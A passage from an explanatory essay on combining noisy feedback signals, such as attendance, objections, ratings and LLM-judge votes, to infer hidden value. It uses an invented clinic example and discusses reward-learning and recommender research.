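Suppose the clinic starts with a probability of 0.5 that a message is valuable to a given patient. It assumes that patients attend with probability 0.5 if the message is valuable to them and 0.25 if it isn't, and that they object with probability 0.02 if it is valuable and 0.20 if it isn't. It also assumes that attendance and objections are unrelated once the value is known. (These figures are invented.) For a patient who attends and doesn't object, Bayes' rule gives

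0.5 × 0.5 × 0.98 / (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.80) = 0.71.

| Patient's response | Probability that the message was valuable |
|---|---|
| Attended, no objection | 0.71 |
| Attended, objected | 0.17 |
| Didn't attend, no objection | 0.45 |
| Didn't attend, objected | 0.06 |

To score a message, the clinic averages these probabilities over everyone who received it. If objectors are as likely to attend as other recipients of the same message, the informative message B scores

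0.3456 × 0.71 + 0.0144 × 0.17 + 0.6144 × 0.45 + 0.0256 × 0.06 = 0.53.

The plain message A scores 0.52, the graphic message C 0.42 and the false message D 0.54.

The method puts C last because 30% of its recipients object, but C's exact score depends on whether the objectors are also the patients who attended. If all 30 objectors in every hundred patients attended, C would score 0.40, and if none of them did, it would score 0.44. The score is higher when the people C upset were not tested, because attendance raises the probability of value by 0.26 when a patient doesn't object and by only 0.10 when she does. A clinic might well take the opposite view, that distress is easier to justify if the patient at least had the test.

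### Why the false message comes first

D wins because neither signal reflects that D's statistic is false. Treating objections as stronger evidence doesn't change the result. Even if patients never objected to a message they valued, so that an objection proved the message worthless to that patient, D would still lead B by 0.54 to 0.53.

The sensitivity assumption fails if "valuable" means that a patient would approve of the message if she knew the facts. Patients who believe D's statistic object equally often whether it is true or false, so the clinic can't use their objections to tell which it is. Here s₁ equals s₀, and the formula divides by zero. The clinic would need an anchor that depends on whether the statistic is true, such as patients' answers after the clinic has told them that it invented the statistic.

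More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyses cases in which several reward functions fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. This ambiguity is harmless if all those reward functions lead to the same decision, but in the clinic they don't. A value that ignores truth and a value that requires it can fit the same records of attendance and complaints, yet one leads to D and the other to B.

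Adding a different source of data can remove such ambiguity. Suppose the clinic also uses a fact-checker, which flags 8% of messages that are valuable to the patient and 40% of those that aren't. If the checker flags only D, D's score falls to 0.21 and B comes first with 0.62, narrowly ahead of A.

But this repair depends on assuming that a message's value varies from patient to patient. The clinic could instead suppose that each message is either valuable or not, and multiply the evidence from everyone who received it. If each message had 100 recipients, the odds that D is valuable would be about 1.4 million to 1. The flag would divide those odds by five, to about 280,000 to 1, still far above B's 16,000 to 1. A single flag then has little effect compared with the responses of 100 patients, so a clinic that wants to enforce its ban on invented facts should apply the ban separately.

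### Does one value explain both signals?

The method assumes that attendance and objections both reflect the same hidden value. The clinic can test this by using each signal on its own to estimate the share of patients who valued a message. If 36% of B's recipients attend, for example, the share must be (0.36 − 0.25)/(0.50 − 0.25), or 44%.

| Message | Share who valued it, estimated from attendance | Share who valued it, estimated from objections |
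|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100% |
| B | 44% | 89% |
| C | 68% | −56% |
| D | 80% | 78% |

If the model were right, the two columns would match, apart from chance variation. They nearly match only for D, and C gets a negative share, which is impossible. A clinic that reviewed only the messages where its signals disagreed would therefore review the three honest ones and let the false one through.

Different assumed rates wouldn't fix this. Under the model, a message's attendance and objection rates both depend on the share of patients who valued it, so all the messages would lie on one straight line if we plotted the two rates against each other. These four don't, since B has higher attendance and more objections than A, while D has higher attendance and fewer objections than C.

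The clinic's figures are invented, but surveys of real interventions show the same pattern. Cadario and Chandon (2019), in *Effectiveness or consumer acceptance?*, reviewed research on healthy-eating nudges and found that the more effective ones tended to be less acceptable. Only 43% of respondents approved of the most effective kind, reducing portion and package sizes. *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours*, a systematic review, found that people most readily accept the least intrusive measures, which are often the least effective. They are also more willing to accept measures aimed at other people.

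Yet people seem to care whether a measure works. *Public Acceptability in the UK and USA of Nudging to Reduce Obesity*, a survey about sugary drinks, found that belief that a measure would work was the strongest predictor of accepting it. Cadario and Chandon also found that approval rose with perceived effectiveness.

These findings are compatible if people misjudge what works. Participants in *Who accepts nudges?* rated a default as the most intrusive and least effective of three nudges, although earlier research had found nudges of these kinds to be among the most effective. Telling people which measures work, as Cadario and Chandon recommend, might therefore bring approval more in line with effectiveness, but it probably wouldn't remove objections to intrusion.

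Changes to a nudge's design can affect its acceptability and effectiveness by different amounts. According to *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, making it easier to opt out of a default vegetarian menu sharply raised acceptance and perhaps slightly reduced effectiveness. Letting diners at a buffet take butter without asking a waiter did not significantly raise acceptance, and probably made the nudge less effective. A developer would want to know about the difference between these two changes, but one hidden value can't represent it.

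These surveys measured approval of policies, not recipients' reactions, and they compared one intervention with another. Among patients who receive the same message, those who benefit most may well object least. The assumption of one hidden value may therefore describe differences between patients better than differences between messages, but training requires choosing between messages.

### When two sources contradict each other

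Sometimes each source strongly supports a different conclusion. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say so only to impress her friends, or she may really want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A household robot that learns from her words will be confident that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her behaviour will be confident that she prefers cake, so at least one of them will be wrong.

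The standard way to combine independent evidence is to multiply the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of each piece of evidence under each hypothesis. This works if the models used to calculate them are right, but it can give absurd results if they aren't. Suppose the evidence from Alice's words alone gives toast a 99% chance of being her favourite, pasta 1% and cake 0%, while the evidence from her behaviour alone gives cake 99%, pasta 1% and toast 0%. If all three foods started out equally likely, multiplying rules out both toast and cake. The robot becomes certain that she wants pasta, even though each source alone gave it only a 1% chance.

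Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the robot should instead become less certain. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, takes a reward function learned from each source and produces a range of possible reward functions in three steps:

1. Pick a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behaviour in which a share b comes from an agent pursuing the first reward and the rest from an agent pursuing the second.
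3. Find the single reward function that best explains the whole set, as though one agent had produced it.

Repeating these steps with different values of b gives the range. The researchers prove that an agent pursuing any reward in that range will, on average, behave like some mixture of the two original agents. It therefore does at least as well as the worse of the two, measured by the true reward. This guarantee is modest, since both original agents could be bad.

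They tested the method in a small simulated kitchen, with a planner that avoids closing off options it may want later. One reward strongly favoured cake and the other toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. Cake and toast require dough, while pasta requires flour. Under this method, the robot turned its flour into dough, which kept both cake and toast possible. A more cautious variant lets the weight on each food come from either reward. One of the resulting combinations valued only pasta, so the robot kept its flour.

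The right choice depends on how the sources might be wrong. Keeping the flour wastes time if one source is roughly correct, but using it up could be a mistake if each source is wrong in a different way. In another test, the robot sometimes did nothing, which is a known drawback of caution.

If the clinic gave the method one reward for attendance and one for avoiding objections, the first would favour D and the second A. The method would produce mixtures of D and A, much like the mixture produced by a limit on average objections, and the worst case its guarantee allows would be sending D to everyone. A more useful lesson for the clinic is that disagreement between the signals is a reason to gather information. It could hold back message C, whose signals conflict, and ask patients whether they were glad to have received it. Using the method itself to do this at scale would be hard, because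 it needs a full model of the environment and a lot of computation for every reward it draws.

### Separating several hidden factors

Another response to conflict is to assume more than one hidden factor, which could help when judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in panels of 11 to 20 language models. Their method estimates quality and shared biases separately. They compared it with older methods such as Dawid–Skene (1979), which estimates each judge's error rates assuming that the judges err independently.

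On one dataset of safety comparisons, Dawid–Skene was right 55% of the time, compared with 70% for a simple majority vote and 73% for one version of the new method. On a dataset of toxic comments, Dawid–Skene was right 74% of the time, compared with 69% for the majority vote. Assuming a single hidden truth can therefore improve accuracy or greatly reduce it. One likely reason for the reduction is that Dawid–Skene gives more weight to judges who agree with one another, even when they agree because of a shared bias.

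A method with several factors still has to identify which one is quality. Zhao and colleagues usually assume it is the factor that produces the strongest agreement between judges, and suggest checking a small set of human ratings when this is doubtful. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) gives conditions for recovering the unbiased factors from several people's rewards. Every person's reward must depend on all of those factors, and no misleading factor may influence everyone. Message D breaks the second condition if all the patients believe its statistic.

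YouTube has used several factors to rank its short videos. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes three people who watch the same video to the end. One then scrolls on, one likes it and one dislikes it. Watch time can't distinguish these reactions, so the paper's model infers three quantities for each viewing: consumption, active engagement and valence (whether the reaction is positive or negative).

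The model predicts each response, such as a like or a completed view, from a baseline and the hidden factors. The baseline depends only on the video's length, the viewer's habits and the session. Each response can depend only on the factors relevant to it, so watching depends on consumption, while likes, dislikes and survey answers depend on both engagement and valence. Satisfaction surveys and negative feedback determine which direction of valence is positive. Without such restrictions, the model could mix the three factors freely, and their names would no longer describe what they represent.

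For ranking, Chang and colleagues use consumption and valence but leave out active engagement, because viewers may react strongly to videos they dislike. In a 14-day test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%, with no clear change in the measures YouTube uses to monitor harm. This is better evidence than the Twitter study offered, because it shows an effect on an outcome the company cares about. But separating the hidden factors may not have caused the gain, because the new model differed from the old one in several ways and the team reported no comparison with a version that had only one hidden factor.

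The ranking score also has to combine consumption with valence, so the developer must again decide how much valence a given amount of consumption is worth, as the clinic must for message C.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, separate what a person gains from an item, which they call enrichment, from its immediate pull, which they call temptation. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but in different proportions:

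choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

The key assumption is that f is larger than c, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose c is 0.25 and f is 0.75. A video with a choice score of 7 and a rating score of 5 then has an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 8. If c and f were equal, the two equations would be identical and nobody could separate enrichment from temptation. In practice the weights are unknown too, so the method must estimate them from many people's choices and ratings.

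Recommending the most enriching item isn't always best, because the person may ignore it and do something worse. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The method therefore recommends the item with the highest value of

P(chosen) × its enrichment + P(not chosen) × average enrichment of the alternatives.

An entertaining science programme may do more good than a lecture if the viewer would otherwise gamble online. But it may be best to recommend something dull to a student who would otherwise revise for an exam. The clinic faces a similar problem, since even an inoffensive reminder does no good if patients ignore it.

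In simulations, this method gave 1,000 artificial users more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. It also did best in a test based on real film ratings. But those data didn't include the options people had chosen from, so the researchers simulated the choices. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings, and tested the method on users who behaved as their fitted model predicted. These results show that the method works if the model of behaviour is right, but provide little evidence that the model is right.

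Ratings, like willingness to pay, can also reflect false beliefs. A patient who believed D's invented statistic would probably rate the message as useful, and the method would count her mistake as enrichment.
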